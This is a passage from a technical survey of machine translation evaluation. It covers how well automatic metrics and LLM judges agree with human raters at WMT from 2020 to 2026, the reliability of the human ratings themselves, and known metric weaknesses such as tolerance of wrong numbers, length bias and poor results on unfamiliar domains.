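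WMT measures agreement on relatively favourable material. In 2025, raters saw only the half of the source texts on which the systems' translations differed most in wording. This is a sensible use of a limited budget, since comparing near-identical outputs reveals little. However, translations that differ more in wording probably also differ somewhat more in quality, so agreement might well be lower on the other half.

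### How large a difference raters confirm

A developer can't tell from these statistics whether an improvement of, say, 0.01 on COMET is meaningful. Lavie and colleagues estimated this by comparing pairs of systems in the 14 language pairs that had references. They ran a significance test on the human scores for each pair of systems and fitted a curve for the probability that the raters would confirm a given metric difference. They did the same with a test on the metric's own scores. The table shows the metric differences at which each probability reaches 80%.

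| Metric | Metric's own scores show a significant difference | Raters confirm a significant difference |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU (0 to 100) | 0.87 | 3.0 |
| COMET-22 | 0.0041 | 0.017 |
| CometKiwi | 0.0046 | 0.048 |
| MetricX-25 | 0.64 | 2.9 |
| GPT-4.1 as a judge (0 to 100) | 1.5 | 6.1 |

For most of these metrics, the score difference needed for raters to agree with the metric is three to five times the difference needed for statistical significance on the metric's own scores. For CometKiwi it is about ten times. A significance test on a metric's scores can show only that the metric would probably score the same system higher on other segments. A metric biased towards that system would too, so "statistically significant" is a much weaker claim about translation quality than it sounds.

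The thresholds also vary by language pair. In the 2024 data, the smallest BLEU difference that raters would confirm was 1.4 points for Japanese–Chinese, 5.4 for English–German and 11 for English–Spanish, though the last estimate was very unstable. The common belief that two BLEU points make a noticeable improvement was therefore much too optimistic for English–German and English–Spanish. COMET-22's thresholds varied less, from 0.017 to 0.021.

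Kocmi, Zouhar, Federmann and Post used a less demanding standard in 2024. They estimated how large a difference in metric score must be for the metric and the raters to prefer the same system 80% of the time, whether or not the human difference is significant. The threshold was 2.34 points for BLEU and 0.0056 for COMET-22. A developer who reads that COMET gains above some value are "80% reliable" needs to know which standard the value comes from, because the thresholds under the two standards differ here by a factor of three.

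These thresholds apply to averages over a test set. If one translation of a sentence scores 0.017 higher than another on COMET-22, that alone is weak evidence that it is better.

### Results from 2024 to 2026

In 2024, MetricX-24 and xCOMET won WMT's metrics task, and networks fitted to human ratings clearly outperformed metrics based on word matching. The 2025 results looked quite different. The table gives averages for selected metrics over the 14 language pairs that had reference translations.

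| Metric | Systems (SPA) | Segments (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, prompted | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| TASER with references (o3) | 0.846 | 0.549 |
| Claude 4, prompted | 0.833 | 0.352 |
| YiSi-1 | 0.791 | 0.558 |
| BLEU | 0.770 | 0.543 |
| MetricX-25 | 0.711 | 0.530 |
| COMET-22 | 0.709 | 0.539 |
| SENTINEL-CAND (reads only the translation) | 0.572 | 0.494 |
| CometKiwi | 0.526 | 0.484 |
| SENTINEL-SRC (reads only the source) | 0.509 | 0.193 |

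Claude 4 shows the invented table's pattern in real data, with one of the best results on systems and one of the worst on segments. Ties may be part of the reason, since prompted judges tend to give round numbers. Averaged over a large test set, such coarse scores can still rank systems well.

CometKiwi's result is more worrying for anyone who wants to use it as a reward. It uses both the source and the translation, yet it agreed with raters slightly less than SENTINEL-CAND, which scores the translation without the source and so can't measure whether the meaning is right. On these texts, any benefit from the source was too small to show in CometKiwi's results.

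Part of the explanation is that some teams had tuned their systems on automatic metrics, the risk that Kocmi and colleagues flagged in their preliminary ranking. Lavie and colleagues therefore recomputed SPA using only systems unlikely to have been tuned this way, mostly general language models and public translation services. COMET-22 rose from 0.709 to 0.770 and MetricX-25 from 0.711 to 0.756, while BLEU and GPT-4.1 hardly changed. COMET-22 now matched BLEU and came close to YiSi-1, which scored 0.789. CometKiwi gained much less, reaching only 0.551.

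SENTINEL-CAND rose by 0.112, even more than COMET-22, although developers have little reason to tune a system on it. Its encoder is similar to COMET's, and it was also trained on WMT ratings, so it may share some of COMET's biases. If so, switching to a related metric isn't a safe way to evaluate a COMET-tuned system. Lavie and colleagues warn against evaluating a system with any metric used in its training.

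Agreement also depended on the quality of the references. In three language pairs, raters ranked the human reference in the middle of the systems or lower. System-level agreement for BLEU, chrF and YiSi-1 was about 0.15 to 0.16 lower in those pairs than in pairs where the reference ranked alone at the top. For COMET-22, which also uses the source text, it was only 0.043 lower.

The organisers expanded the task from 16 language pairs to 21 for 2026. Their report on it is subtitled "Compact Open Models are Competitive Quality Evaluators", according to the conference programme in Machine Translate's *WMT26*. In *CompactQE*, Guttmann, Fraś and colleagues found something similar using open language models with fewer than 30 billion parameters. From one prompt, each model produces a score, a list of errors and a corrected translation. This approach agreed with raters about systems better than traditional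 neural metrics and fine-tuned models did. That is useful for a company that can't send confidential documents to an outside provider, but it doesn't establish that the same models can choose among several translations of a single document.

### Eight translations of one source

Best-of-n uses a metric to make that choice, keeping the highest-scoring of n candidates. Only the differences between the candidates' scores matter, so if the metric scores them all ten points too high because the source is easy, best-of-n still keeps the same candidate.

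The same is true of much reinforcement learning, the kind of training in which a policy learns from rewards. In many methods, the policy produces several outputs for one source, and the training program computes

advantage = reward − average reward for the same source.

Training makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. It doesn't help if a metric scores translations of easy sources higher, because the subtraction removes any amount that all the outputs share. If the metric ranks the outputs in the wrong order, training will make some of the worse ones more likely. Developers often choose a metric by its system-level agreement, which is therefore the wrong statistic for either purpose.

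Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026) tested this ordering in *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*. They took 198 English–Chinese and 200 English–Russian source texts from WMT 2025, each about a paragraph long. For each text, they randomly selected eight translations from up to 18 systems. They then compared the ranking from human ESA scores with the rankings from six versions of CometKiwi and MetricX and from several prompted judges.

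The metrics scored each translation separately. The judges saw two translations at a time and chose a winner or declared a tie. Language models often favour whichever text comes first or second, so Wu and colleagues presented every pair in both orders. If S[i, j] is 1 when candidate i beats candidate j with i shown first, −1 when it loses and 0 for a tie, the candidate's total is

score(i) = Σⱼ S[i, j] − Σⱼ S[j, i].

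Eight candidates need 56 judgements per source, compared with eight for a metric. In the table, tau is in percent, and "best found" is how often the scorer's first choice was the translation that raters scored highest. Choosing at random would give a tau of 0 and find the best translation 12.5% of the time.

| Scorer | Chinese: tau | Chinese: best found | Russian: tau | Russian: best found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
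| Gemini 3.5 Flash, reasoning | 23.1 | 17.7% | 30.8 | 37.0% |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | 20.8 | 19.7% | 30.8 | 36.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, no reasoning | 16.7 | 21.7% | 22.4 | 29.5% |
| COMET-Kiwi-23-XXL | 5.2 | 14.1% | 8.6 | – |
| MetricX-24-Hybrid-XXL | 2.3 | 18.2% | 6.4 | 17.5% |

COMET-Kiwi-23-XXL, a large 2023 version of CometKiwi, had the highest tau of the six metrics in both languages. If we ignore ties, its tau of 5.2 for Chinese means it ordered about 53% of pairs correctly. The best judges did clearly better, with taus of 23.1 and 30.8, which correspond to about 62% and 65%, but they still put about a third of the pairs in the wrong order.

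For best-of-n, finding the top candidate matters more than ordering the rest, and by that standard the Chinese results are less clear. MetricX-24-Hybrid-XXL found the best translation slightly more often than Gemini 3.5 Flash with reasoning, despite a far lower tau. With 198 texts, a difference of a few points could easily be chance. In Russian, the judges' advantage is too large to be chance. Wu and colleagues did not report the average human score of the chosen translations, which would show how much a user gains from the better choices.

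Weaker judges often changed their verdict when the translations changed places. In Chinese, Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning did so for 51.4% of pairs, compared with 13.5% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Opposite verdicts cancel out as a tie, which lowers tau. The totals were less affected because each combines 14 verdicts, so some of the inconsistency averages out. With reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Flash had a tau of only 16.0 in Russian, but its Spearman correlation, which compares the two rankings of the candidates, was 38.3, not far below Gemini 3.5 Flash's 41.7.

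The test has important limits. It covers only two language pairs, both with plenty of text for language models to learn from. The team was testing the method it had chosen for its own WMT entry, and the metrics date from 2022 to 2024, so MetricX-25 is missing. Noise in the human ratings also lowers tau for every judge and metric, and without a figure for how well one rater's ranking predicts another's, we can't tell how far 30.8 is from the best achievable result. Noise alone probably doesn't explain the gap between the judges and the metrics, though, because both were compared with the same ratings.

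The candidates came from many systems, including some whose developers may have tuned them on metrics. This may have put CometKiwi and MetricX at a disadvantage. But eight translations from a single model would probably be closer in quality, and so harder for any scorer to rank.

It is also unclear why the judges did better. They used much larger language models than the metrics did, and they compared two translations side by side. Wu and colleagues did not test the same models scoring one translation at a time. In WMT's 2025 results, GPT-4.1 scored translations one at a time and was less accurate on segments than COMET-22. This suggests that side-by-side comparison matters, but only weakly, because WMT tested other languages and used a different statistic. Testing a fitted metric that compares two translations, such as PEAR, would help separate the effect of the comparison from that of the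 larger model.

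## When the human ratings are at fault

All these measures of agreement treat the human score as correct, so every difference between a metric and the raters counts as the metric's mistake. WMT's organisers make the same assumption. When Kocmi and colleagues released their automatic ranking for 2025, they wrote that the human evaluation would replace it because human evaluation was "more reliable". They were probably right that year, since some teams had tuned their systems on metrics. But raters make mistakes too, and in 2020 most metrics came closer to the experts' ranking than WMT's own raters did.

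### Crowd workers and experts in 2020

In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) re-rated translations from WMT 2020. They used the English–German test set (1,418 segments) and the Chinese–English test set (2,000 segments), with ten translations of each segment. Human translators produced three of the German versions and two of the English ones, and the rest came from the top machine systems and a few others added for variety. Three professional translators rated each segment, marking errors using MQM with the whole document in view.

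WMT's original raters were researchers and translators for English–German, and crowd workers for Chinese–English. The crowd workers compared each English translation with a human reference instead of the Chinese source. Freitag and colleagues also had new crowd workers and a separate group of professionals score the translations on a scale from 0 to 6. Both groups used the same scale, so a difference between their scores is more likely to come from the raters than from the procedure.

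The table shows where each group ranked some of the translations. WMT ranked only nine of the ten Chinese–English versions, because the tenth was the reference.

| Translation | WMT's raters | Crowd, 0 to 6 | Professionals, 0 to 6 | Professionals, MQM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese–English: human B | 9 | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| Chinese–English: VolcTrans | 1 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Chinese–English: DiDi NLP | 2 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
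| Chinese–English: Online-B | 5 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| English–German: human P | 10 | 5 | 3 | 3 |

WMT's crowd workers ranked a professional human translation last. Both groups of professionals ranked it above every machine system, and its average MQM penalty was 3.62, compared with 5.03 for the best machine system. The order of the machine systems also changed, although every group except the new crowd workers ranked VolcTrans highest among them.

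Linguists produced Human P by rewording an existing reference as heavily as they could, with new synonyms and sentence structures. WMT's raters put it last, while the professionals ranked it above all the machine translations. Freitag and colleagues take this as support for the idea that less expert raters prefer literal translations, which are easier to check against the source. The crowd workers also barely distinguished between the translations. On the 0 to 6 scale, their averages for the ten German versions ranged from 4.85 to 5.31, while the professionals' ranged from 3.32 to 5.16.

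The metrics agreed more with the experts' MQM ratings than with WMT's own human ratings. Averaged over all the metrics in WMT's 2020 contest, Kendall's tau for the ranking of German machine translation systems was 0.44 against WMT's ratings and 0.64 against MQM. For Chinese–English, it was 0.31 against WMT's ratings and 0.44 against MQM. Almost every metric matched the MQM ranking more closely than WMT's human scores did.

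This evidence is limited because it covers only seven machine systems for German and eight for Chinese–English, and the Chinese–English averages could easily be due to chance. In that language pair, simple string metrics such as BLEU instead agreed more with the crowd's ranking (a tau of 0.51) than with the experts' (0.34). That may be because the crowd workers, like BLEU, compared the output with a reference.

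The metrics also did badly on human translations. When Freitag and colleagues added these to the systems being ranked, the metrics' average tau against MQM fell from 0.64 to 0.12 for German and from 0.44 to 0.16 for Chinese–English. The experts ranked human translations clearly above machine translations, but the metrics mostly failed to do so, a mistake similar to the crowd's.

### How closely raters agree

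Even trained specialists differ in strictness. In the 2020 MQM ratings, the most lenient of the six English–German raters gave an average penalty of 1.69 per segment and the strictest gave 2.45. For Chinese–English, the range was from 3.50 to 6.27. These differences do little harm if each rater scores every system's version of a document, as these raters did, because a strict rater affects all the systems alike. They would distort the ranking if the strictest rater scored most of one system's output.

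Raters also disagree about which translations are better. The two groups of professionals in Freitag and colleagues' study ranked the systems in much the same order, but their scores for single segments correlated with a tau of only about 0.5. Averaging solves much of this problem but requires many ratings. Freitag and colleagues estimated that each system needs 951 MQM ratings for English–German and 3,720 for Chinese–English to reach an expected tau of 0.9 with the ranking from their full data.

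WMT measured agreement in 2025 by giving every rater of a language pair the same set of translations, about an hour's work. Kocmi and colleagues report the average Pearson correlation between two raters' scores:

| Language pair | Raters | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| English–Egyptian Arabic | 3 | 0.96 |
| English–Bhojpuri | 4 | 0.85 |
| English–Icelandic | 5 | 0.69 |
| English–Estonian | 8 | 0.53 |
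| English–Russian | 6 | 0.36 |
| English–Japanese | 40 | 0.28 |
| English–Chinese | 39 | 0.23 |
| English–Maasai | 4 | 0.17 |

These figures are hard to compare because the correlation between raters, like that between a metric and raters, falls when translations are similar in quality. The best Maasai system averaged 11.5 points out of 100, so its raters were mostly comparing very bad translations. The Chinese and Japanese raters, who were professional translators or linguists with experience of the task, may have had the opposite problem of comparing many good ones. *Attaining the Unattainable?* (2018) avoids this problem by comparing raters on a single set of Chinese–English translations. Professional translators agreed with each other more than non-experts did, and they saw a wider gap between human and machine translation.

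A high correlation doesn't guarantee accuracy either, because agreement between raters measures their noise but doesn't measure any bias they share. For example, three raters who all overlook the waiting oven in the bakery notice agree perfectly.

### Metrics against a second group of raters

If raters agree only moderately with each other, a metric can't be expected to agree with them perfectly. Proietti, Perrella and Navigli (2025), in *Has Machine Translation Evaluation Achieved Human Parity?*, worked out a realistic target. They treated one set of WMT's MQM ratings as the truth, then used the same two statistics to compare it with metrics' scores and with other people's ratings of the same translations. No rater contributed to more than one set.

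| Test set | Scorer | Systems (SPA) | Segments (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–German, 2020 | Other MQM specialists | 0.965 | 0.589 |
| | BLEURT-20 | 0.855 | 0.517 |
| English–German, 2023 | Other MQM specialists | 0.935 | 0.584 |
| | MetricX-23, no reference | 0.921 | 0.625 |
| | ESA raters | 0.904 | 0.467 |
| English–Spanish, 2024 | ESA raters | 0.801 | 0.638 |
| | CometKiwi-XXL | 0.861 | 0.672 |

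In 2020, a second group of specialists predicted the first group's ratings much better than any metric did. By 2023, the best metrics matched the specialists on systems and beat them on segments. Even with the same MQM procedure, another set of ratings for the 2023 German translations scored only 0.889 on systems and 0.467 on segments, about the same as the ESA raters.

Proietti and colleagues, who compared metrics with human raters on seven test sets covering four language directions, nevertheless call it premature to say that metrics have reached human level. One reason is that the segment statistic seems to favour continuous scores, while people give whole numbers or sums of fixed penalties. Some of the human ratings were also poor. On the 2023 German set, which had only 145 usable segments, most of the human raters were in the same statistical group as BLEU.

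They also caution that the translations may have been too easy to judge. On the 2024 Spanish set, a control metric that doesn't use the source text matched the ESA raters at the system level and beat them at the segment level. Those translations may have differed only in small points of fluency, in which case the test barely measures whether a metric can detect errors in meaning.

The most important caution for reward models is that a metric fitted to MQM ratings may have learned the raters' habits. If those specialists are unusually hard on awkward style, the metric can learn to be equally hard on it, and so agree with their ratings more closely than an equally competent but more lenient specialist would. Proietti and colleagues point to a 2024 metric that reached exceptionally high agreement because its developers had explicitly tuned it to individual raters. Its score is evidence of how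 predictable those raters are, and much weaker evidence about the translations.

MetricX-25's weak results in 2025 add to the doubts. A human specialist would presumably have handled that year's longer and harder texts better, but WMT didn't test this.

### A small human study against a biased metric

A metric can beat human raters even if it captures translation quality less well than they do. Wei and Jia (2021) explain why in *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level*. Human ratings may be right on average, but a small sample of them can be far off. A metric is somewhat wrong on average, but it can score thousands of segments at almost no cost, so its average score hardly varies from sample to sample.

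Suppose a developer wants to know how much better system A is than system B, on a scale of 100. For each segment, raters score both translations, and the difference between the two scores varies from segment to segment with a standard deviation of 20 points. After 100 segments, the average difference has a standard error of

20 / √100 = 2 points.

A metric overstates the difference by 1 point, which is its bias, and has a standard error of 0.5 because it scores many more segments. Its typical error combines the two:

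√(1² + 0.5²) ≈ 1.12 points.

The metric is therefore closer to the truth than the small human study. The human ratings become as accurate as the metric at n = 320 segments, where their standard error, 20/√n, falls to 1.12. With 1,000 segments it falls to 0.63, whereas the error of a metric with a bias of 1 point stays at 1 or more however much text it scores.

The metric can pick the wrong winner even though its typical error is smaller than the raters'. Suppose A is truly better by half a point, but the metric's 1-point bias favours B. The metric then picks B about 84% of the time, and scoring more text raises that percentage. The raters, with their 100 segments, pick A about 60% of the time, which is only slightly better than chance. Metrics do better than raters only on average, over many comparisons in which the bias is usually smaller than the real difference or favours the better system.

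Wei and Jia tested this on 261 systems that had translated into English for WMT between 2016 and 2019, which gave 1,324 pairs of systems. BERTScore disagreed with the human choice in 10.2% of comparisons. Bias accounted for 8.6 of those percentage points, so a larger test set would hardly have helped. Even so, BERTScore picked the better system about as reliably as a human study with 600 judgements per system.

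They also estimated how many human judgements it takes to detect small differences between systems. Suppose a rater with no noise always gave a translation the average of the scores all raters would give it. Because translations vary in quality, even this rater would need to make at least 10,000 judgements to reliably detect a difference of 1 point. The top five Chinese–English systems at WMT in 2019 were within 3 points of each other.

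The argument depends on the metric's bias being small and constant. In the same study, the bias of metrics for summaries was too large. ROUGE, which counts words shared with reference summaries, scored the worse of two summarisation systems higher 29.6% of the time, almost entirely because of bias. That test covered only 17 systems, but it shows the result for translation doesn't necessarily hold for other kinds of text.

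The metric's bias can also vary with the systems being compared. A bias that cancels between two similar machine systems may not cancel between a machine and a human translator, as the metrics' poor results on human translations in 2020 suggest. The same happens if one developer has tuned a system on the metric. If the bias in the invented example rises from 1 point to 4, the metric's typical error becomes 4.03, and human ratings of about 25 segments are enough to be more accurate than the metric.

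Wei and Jia also assume that the human ratings are unbiased, though they acknowledge this is doubtful. Their data came from crowd workers and researchers using Direct Assessment. If such raters favour literal translations by 1.5 points, their typical error can never fall below 1.5, because rating more segments or hiring more of the same raters reduces only the noise. The metric in the example would therefore always have the smaller error.

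### Human translations that rate below machine ones

At WMT 2025, the human reference was in the top group for only six of 15 language pairs. In the other nine, a metric that scores a top-group machine translation above the reference agrees with the raters. Whether the metric is also right depends on why the raters marked the reference down.

The reference may have been weak. Kocmi and colleagues note that the references came from various agencies, that a different sponsor paid for each language pair, and that the organisers deliberately chose difficult texts for much of the test set. The English–Russian reference is a likely example. Two language models judging 13 references gave it the lowest average score, and human raters placed it in the third group.

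The Icelandic reference shows the risk of relying on such judges. It had the second-lowest automatic score, but the raters ranked it alone in first place, 20 points ahead of the best machine system. Much of the low score came from one judge, Command A, whose developers had not optimised it for Icelandic. Command A rated the reference 15 points lower than GPT-4.1 did.

Raters may also undervalue free translation. This was a particular risk when WMT gave them a reference translation to compare with. In the 2019 German–English evaluation, discussed in *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation* (2020), raters scored a second human translation against the first. They may have marked the second down just for using different words, which would have helped the best machine system match its score.

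Raters in 2025 worked from the source, but their expertise may still have affected how they scored the reference. In six of the 15 language pairs, the raters were professional translators or experienced linguists, and the reference was in the top group in five of the six. The other nine pairs used mixed teams that included researchers and students, or paid crowd workers, and the reference reached the top group in only one. That fits the 2020 finding that experts rate human translations higher. The evidence is weak, though, because the agencies, how well the machine systems handled the language and, in two cases, the rating procedure varied along with the raters.

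Automatic judges seem to have a similar preference. In *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task*, Kim, Park and Kim (2026) scored the 2026 systems with three prompts to GPT-4.1 mini. Human-corrected machine translations had an average rank of 1.3, and translations that people had written from scratch had an average rank of 13.3. In the two language pairs with both kinds, Czech–German and Czech–Vietnamese, the corrected version came first and the one from scratch came fifteenth. Kim and colleagues suggest that the judge may reward polished text or penalise wording that departs from the structure of the source, but they had no human ratings to decide between the two.

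Finally, machine translations may really be better than human ones, though earlier claims of this kind have not held up well. In 2018, Microsoft researchers found no significant difference between their system and professional translators on Chinese–English news. Läubli, Castilho and colleagues re-examined the claim in *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation* and found significantly fewer errors in the human translations. They attributed the earlier result to the evaluation's design, including the choice of raters and the lack of surrounding text. Some of the Chinese source texts were also translations from English, which had helped the machine. On texts originally written in Chinese, the human translators were significantly better.

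WMT has since removed several of these flaws. In 2025 all the source texts were originals, and raters saw them as documents. Gemini 2.5 Pro was in the top group in 14 language pairs, which is hard to explain by raters' preference for literal wording alone. The best systems now probably match or beat an ordinary commissioned translation in some languages. It is less clear how often they beat a good one, because few of these evaluations combined expert raters with references of known quality.

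### Whose mistake is it?

When a metric gives a low score to a translation that raters scored highly, the raters may have made a mistake. If so, experts who re-rate it with more time, or with another translation alongside, should move towards the metric's score. This happened at WMT in 2020, when a first round of human ratings contradicted most metrics about which of two systems was better but a second round, according to Wei and Jia, supported the metrics. Collecting more ratings will correct careless mistakes, but correcting a blind spot that the raters share requires different raters or a different procedure.

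If the experts look again and stand by the high score, the metric is probably wrong. This seems to be true of the Icelandic reference, and further human ratings of that translation would be useful only as training data for a better metric.

Metrics and human ratings sometimes disagree because they measure different things, even though neither is mistaken. An MQM score, for example, depends on how errors are weighted. Freitag and colleagues fixed the weight of a minor error at 1, tried weights from 1 to 10 for a major error, and chose 5 because it gave a good balance between stable rankings and the ability to tell systems apart. They also set the penalty for most minor punctuation errors at 0.1. With a major weight of 5, a translation with one major error ranks below one with four minor errors that each count 1. With a weight of 3 it ranks higher, even if everyone agrees about every error.

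People can disagree in the same way about how literal a translation should be. A technical publisher may want each sentence to follow the source closely, while a literary one may want a translator willing to depart from it. Poibeau, in *On "Human Parity" and "Super Human Performance" in Machine Translation Evaluation*, argues that claims of parity hold only for a few languages, certain kinds of document and very literal translations, and that human translation involves much more than automatic systems capture. Averaging the two publishers' ratings would produce a standard that neither holds. A developer who trains a metric or a reward model on ratings has to decide whose standard it should follow.

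## Errors that learned metrics make on ordinary translations

Writing "1980" where the source has "1970" is an error by any publisher's standard, but COMET can score a translation with that mistake above one without it. Learned metrics make such scoring errors even when nobody has tuned the translation system to raise its score.

### Wrong numbers and names

Amrhein and Sennrich (2022), in *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, looked for COMET's weak spots by using it to choose translations. A translation model produced 100 varied candidates for each sentence, and they kept the one that COMET scored as most similar, on average, to the others. This is minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding. For comparison, they repeated the choice with string metrics such as chrF++. One of their German sentences concerns a musician who left a band:

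- Source: "Schon drei Jahre nach der Gründung verließ Green die Band 1970."
- Choice with chrF++: "Already three years after the foundation, Green left the band in 1970."
- Choice with COMET: "Three years after the creation, Green left the band in 1980."

Across German–English and English–German, 4.4% of the numbers were wrong when translations were chosen with BLEU, and 4.6% with chrF++. The error rate was 7.2% with a COMET model trained on DA scores and 16.6% with one trained on MQM scores.

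Picking from 100 rough candidates is an unusual use of a metric, so Amrhein and Sennrich also changed one detail at a time in a good translation and measured how far the DA-trained COMET's score fell. In the first version of this test, an unrelated sentence scored 1.3 to 1.6 points lower than the good translation.

| Detail changed | Loss, compared with 100 machine translations | Loss, compared with two human translations |
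|---|---|---|
| Number | 0.037 | 0.068 |
| Name | 0.068 | 0.123 |
| Ordinary noun | 0.232 | 0.360 |

The comparison is a little unfair, because changing a letter in a noun usually produces a misspelling, while changing a digit produces another valid number. But the gap remains when whole words are replaced. In German–English, a wrong noun lowered the score by 0.320 and a wrong number by 0.064. BLEU and chrF scores fell more for wrong numbers and names than for wrong nouns.

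In a 2021 WMT test, COMET usually scored a correct human translation above one with swapped numbers. But the penalty for a wrong number is small, so a translation with the wrong year can score higher than a correct one if its wording is slightly better elsewhere.

*ACES* (Amrhein, Moghe and Guillou, 2022) contains tests for 68 kinds of problem, from altered characters to errors that take world knowledge to detect. *ACES* (2023) describes the collection's resubmission to WMT the following year. Each test pairs a good translation with an incorrect one, and a metric passes if it scores the good one higher. For the bakery notice, the pair might be "doesn't open until nine" and "doesn't open until ten". A pass shows that the metric penalises the error, but not that the penalty is large enough to outweigh a difference in style. After testing the metrics from WMT 2022, Amrhein and colleagues advised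 developers to make metrics rely more on the source and less on overlap with the reference.

None of WMT's four challenge sets in 2025 focused on numbers or names, so it is unclear whether the newest metrics still have this weakness. One of the four, CoDrift, tested translations that start faithfully and then drift into fluent but irrelevant text, as if the bakery notice continued with a remark about the history of bread. Lavie and colleagues report that reference-free metrics such as CometKiwi and MetricX often score such translations highly. MetricX-24's developers added training examples of fluent text unrelated to the source, but that may not help much when the first half of the translation is correct.

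### Scoring without the source or the translation

A metric can also agree with raters for the wrong reasons. Perrella, Proietti and colleagues (2024), in *Guardians of the Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation*, built the sentinel metrics to detect this. They trained SENTINEL-SRC on the source alone and SENTINEL-CAND on the translation alone, using WMT ratings from 2017 to 2022.

The table shows where some metrics ranked by correlation with human scores on the Chinese–English translations from WMT 2023. Metrics that did not differ significantly share a rank.

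| Metric | All translations pooled | Translations of the same source |
|---|---|---|
| XCOMET-Ensemble | 1 | 2 |
| SENTINEL-CAND | 3 | 11 |
| SENTINEL-SRC | 4 | 14 |
| GEMBA-MQM (prompted GPT-4) | 7 | 1 |
| COMET | 9 | 4 |
| BLEURT-20 | 10 | 4 |
| BLEU | 19 | 11 |

SENTINEL-SRC, a program that scores translations from the source text alone, beat COMET, BLEURT and GPT-4 when all translations were pooled, by identifying sources that tend to be translated badly. WMT's segment-level accuracy now compares only translations of the same source, which corrects the statistic and puts SENTINEL-SRC at the bottom, but doesn't change what the metrics have learned.

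Perrella and colleagues found that XCOMET-Ensemble's pooled scores correlated more strongly with SENTINEL-SRC's scores (0.750) than with human scores (0.650). The same was true of MetricX-23 (0.690 and 0.625). These comparisons somewhat overstate the problem, because the sentinels have much the same design and training data as the metrics, and noise in the human scores lowers any correlation with them. Still, SENTINEL-SRC can only predict how well translations of a given source usually turn out, and the leading metrics' scores seem to reflect a good deal of that same prediction.

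A metric's rank still depends on the statistic used to evaluate it. *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (2025) compared four segment-level statistics on WMT 2024 data. SENTINEL-CAND ranked from 6th to 16th, and SENTINEL-SRC ranked 13th on one statistic and 25th on the other three.

WMT's treatment of ties causes a different distortion. Perrella and colleagues added tiny random amounts to GEMBA-MQM's scores, which are coarse and often tied. The noise contained no information about quality, but it clearly raised GEMBA-MQM's accuracy on test data with few human ties, because WMT's tie threshold is easier to fit to continuous scores.

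### Unfamiliar subject matter

The WMT ratings used to train metrics mostly cover news, conversation, social media and product descriptions. In *Fine-Tuned Machine Translation Metrics Struggle in Unseen Domains*, Zouhar, Ding and colleagues (2024) tested metrics on biomedical abstracts instead. Linguists with medical experience produced about 25,000 MQM ratings of translations in 11 language directions.

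Fluent errors can be hard to notice in medical text. One source sentence describes signs that are not "perfectly specific for trachoma", an eye disease. Here "specific" means that people without the disease seldom have the signs. A translation that uses the everyday word for "precise" might read well and still be wrong.

Agreement with human judgements also depends on the translations being compared, so Zouhar and colleagues measured how far each metric's agreement exceeded the average for BLEU, chrF and TER on the same material. Metrics fitted to human ratings had a much smaller advantage on medical text than on WMT's usual texts, and in some cases none. The advantage of BERTScore and Prism, which use pretrained models but no human ratings, did not shrink in this way.

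This comparison assumes that string metrics work equally well on both kinds of text, but they may work better on medical abstracts, where fixed terms leave less room for paraphrase. COMET was still the best metric on the medical texts, so the result is no reason to go back to BLEU. However, a lead measured on news may shrink considerably on other kinds of text.

### Longer texts and longer wording

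Metrics tend to score a flawless translation lower when another flawless sentence is added to it. Zhang, Xu and colleagues measured this in *Penalizing Length* (2025) across ten language pairs, using professionally revised translations that they treated as error-free. They started with one segment and added the next four from the same document one at a time.

The next test used 1,759 pairs of paraphrases that differed in length, such as "the bakery opens at nine on Mondays" and "on Mondays the bakery doesn't open its doors until nine o'clock". Two professional annotators had independently judged the paraphrases in each pair equal in quality. The losses in the table are on a scale of 100, where a minor error takes off 4 points, and the ranges cover the ten language pairs. An unbiased metric would score the shorter paraphrase higher 50% of the time.

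| Metric, without a reference | Loss from one to five flawless segments | Shorter wording favoured, from English | Shorter wording favoured, into English |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetricX-24 | 4.0–8.0 | 56.4% | 51.9% |
| CometKiwi | 1.5–5.6 | 50.4% | 60.4% |
| xCOMET-XL | – | 52.4% | 53.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, prompted | 5.4–13.5 | 49.9% | 48.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 1.8–8.6 | – | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | – | 40.6% | 42.2% |

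MetricX-24 in effect deducted points for one or two minor errors that weren't there. The revised translations may contain a few unnoticed slips, but Zhang and colleagues argue that these could not explain losses as large as 13.5 points.

If a company discards every translation below a fixed score, a penalty for more content will make it discard too many long ones. The penalty hardly affects the choice between translations of the same source, because they all have roughly the same content. A preference for concise or wordy phrasing does affect that choice. CometKiwi favoured the shorter English version for 75.7% of the Japanese pairs, while Gemini 2.5 Flash tended to favour longer wording in nearly every language. Replacing a fitted metric with a prompted judge can therefore reverse this bias instead of removing it.

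### Wrong languages and rare ones

Some systems at WMT 2025 produced the wrong language, dialect or script. English–Serbian required Cyrillic, so a system that wrote "Pekara je zatvorena ponedeljkom" instead of "Пекара је затворена понедељком" ("the bakery is closed on Mondays") had used the wrong script. Other systems produced Modern Standard Arabic when the task asked for Egyptian Arabic. These systems reached the human evaluation because the automatic scores used to select them showed no major problem.

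Lavie and colleagues then tested whether metrics could find the translations that a rater had scored below 10 out of 100. Their measure, F1, combines the share of flagged translations that were this bad with the share of all such translations that the metric flagged. Each metric used the cut-off that worked best for it on the test data, so these figures overstate how well the metrics would do on new translations.

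| Scorer | Egyptian Arabic | Bhojpuri | Serbian | Icelandic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second human rater | 98% | 78% | 86% | 46% |
| Claude 4 | 77% | 61% | 73% | 49% |
| GPT-4.1 | 84% | 39% | 74% | 54% |
| CometKiwi | 84% | 58% | 55% | 41% |
| MetricX-25 | 77% | 37% | 49% | 42% |
| COMET-22 | 79% | 30% | 42% | 44% |
| SENTINEL-SRC | 76% | 18% | 8% | 26% |

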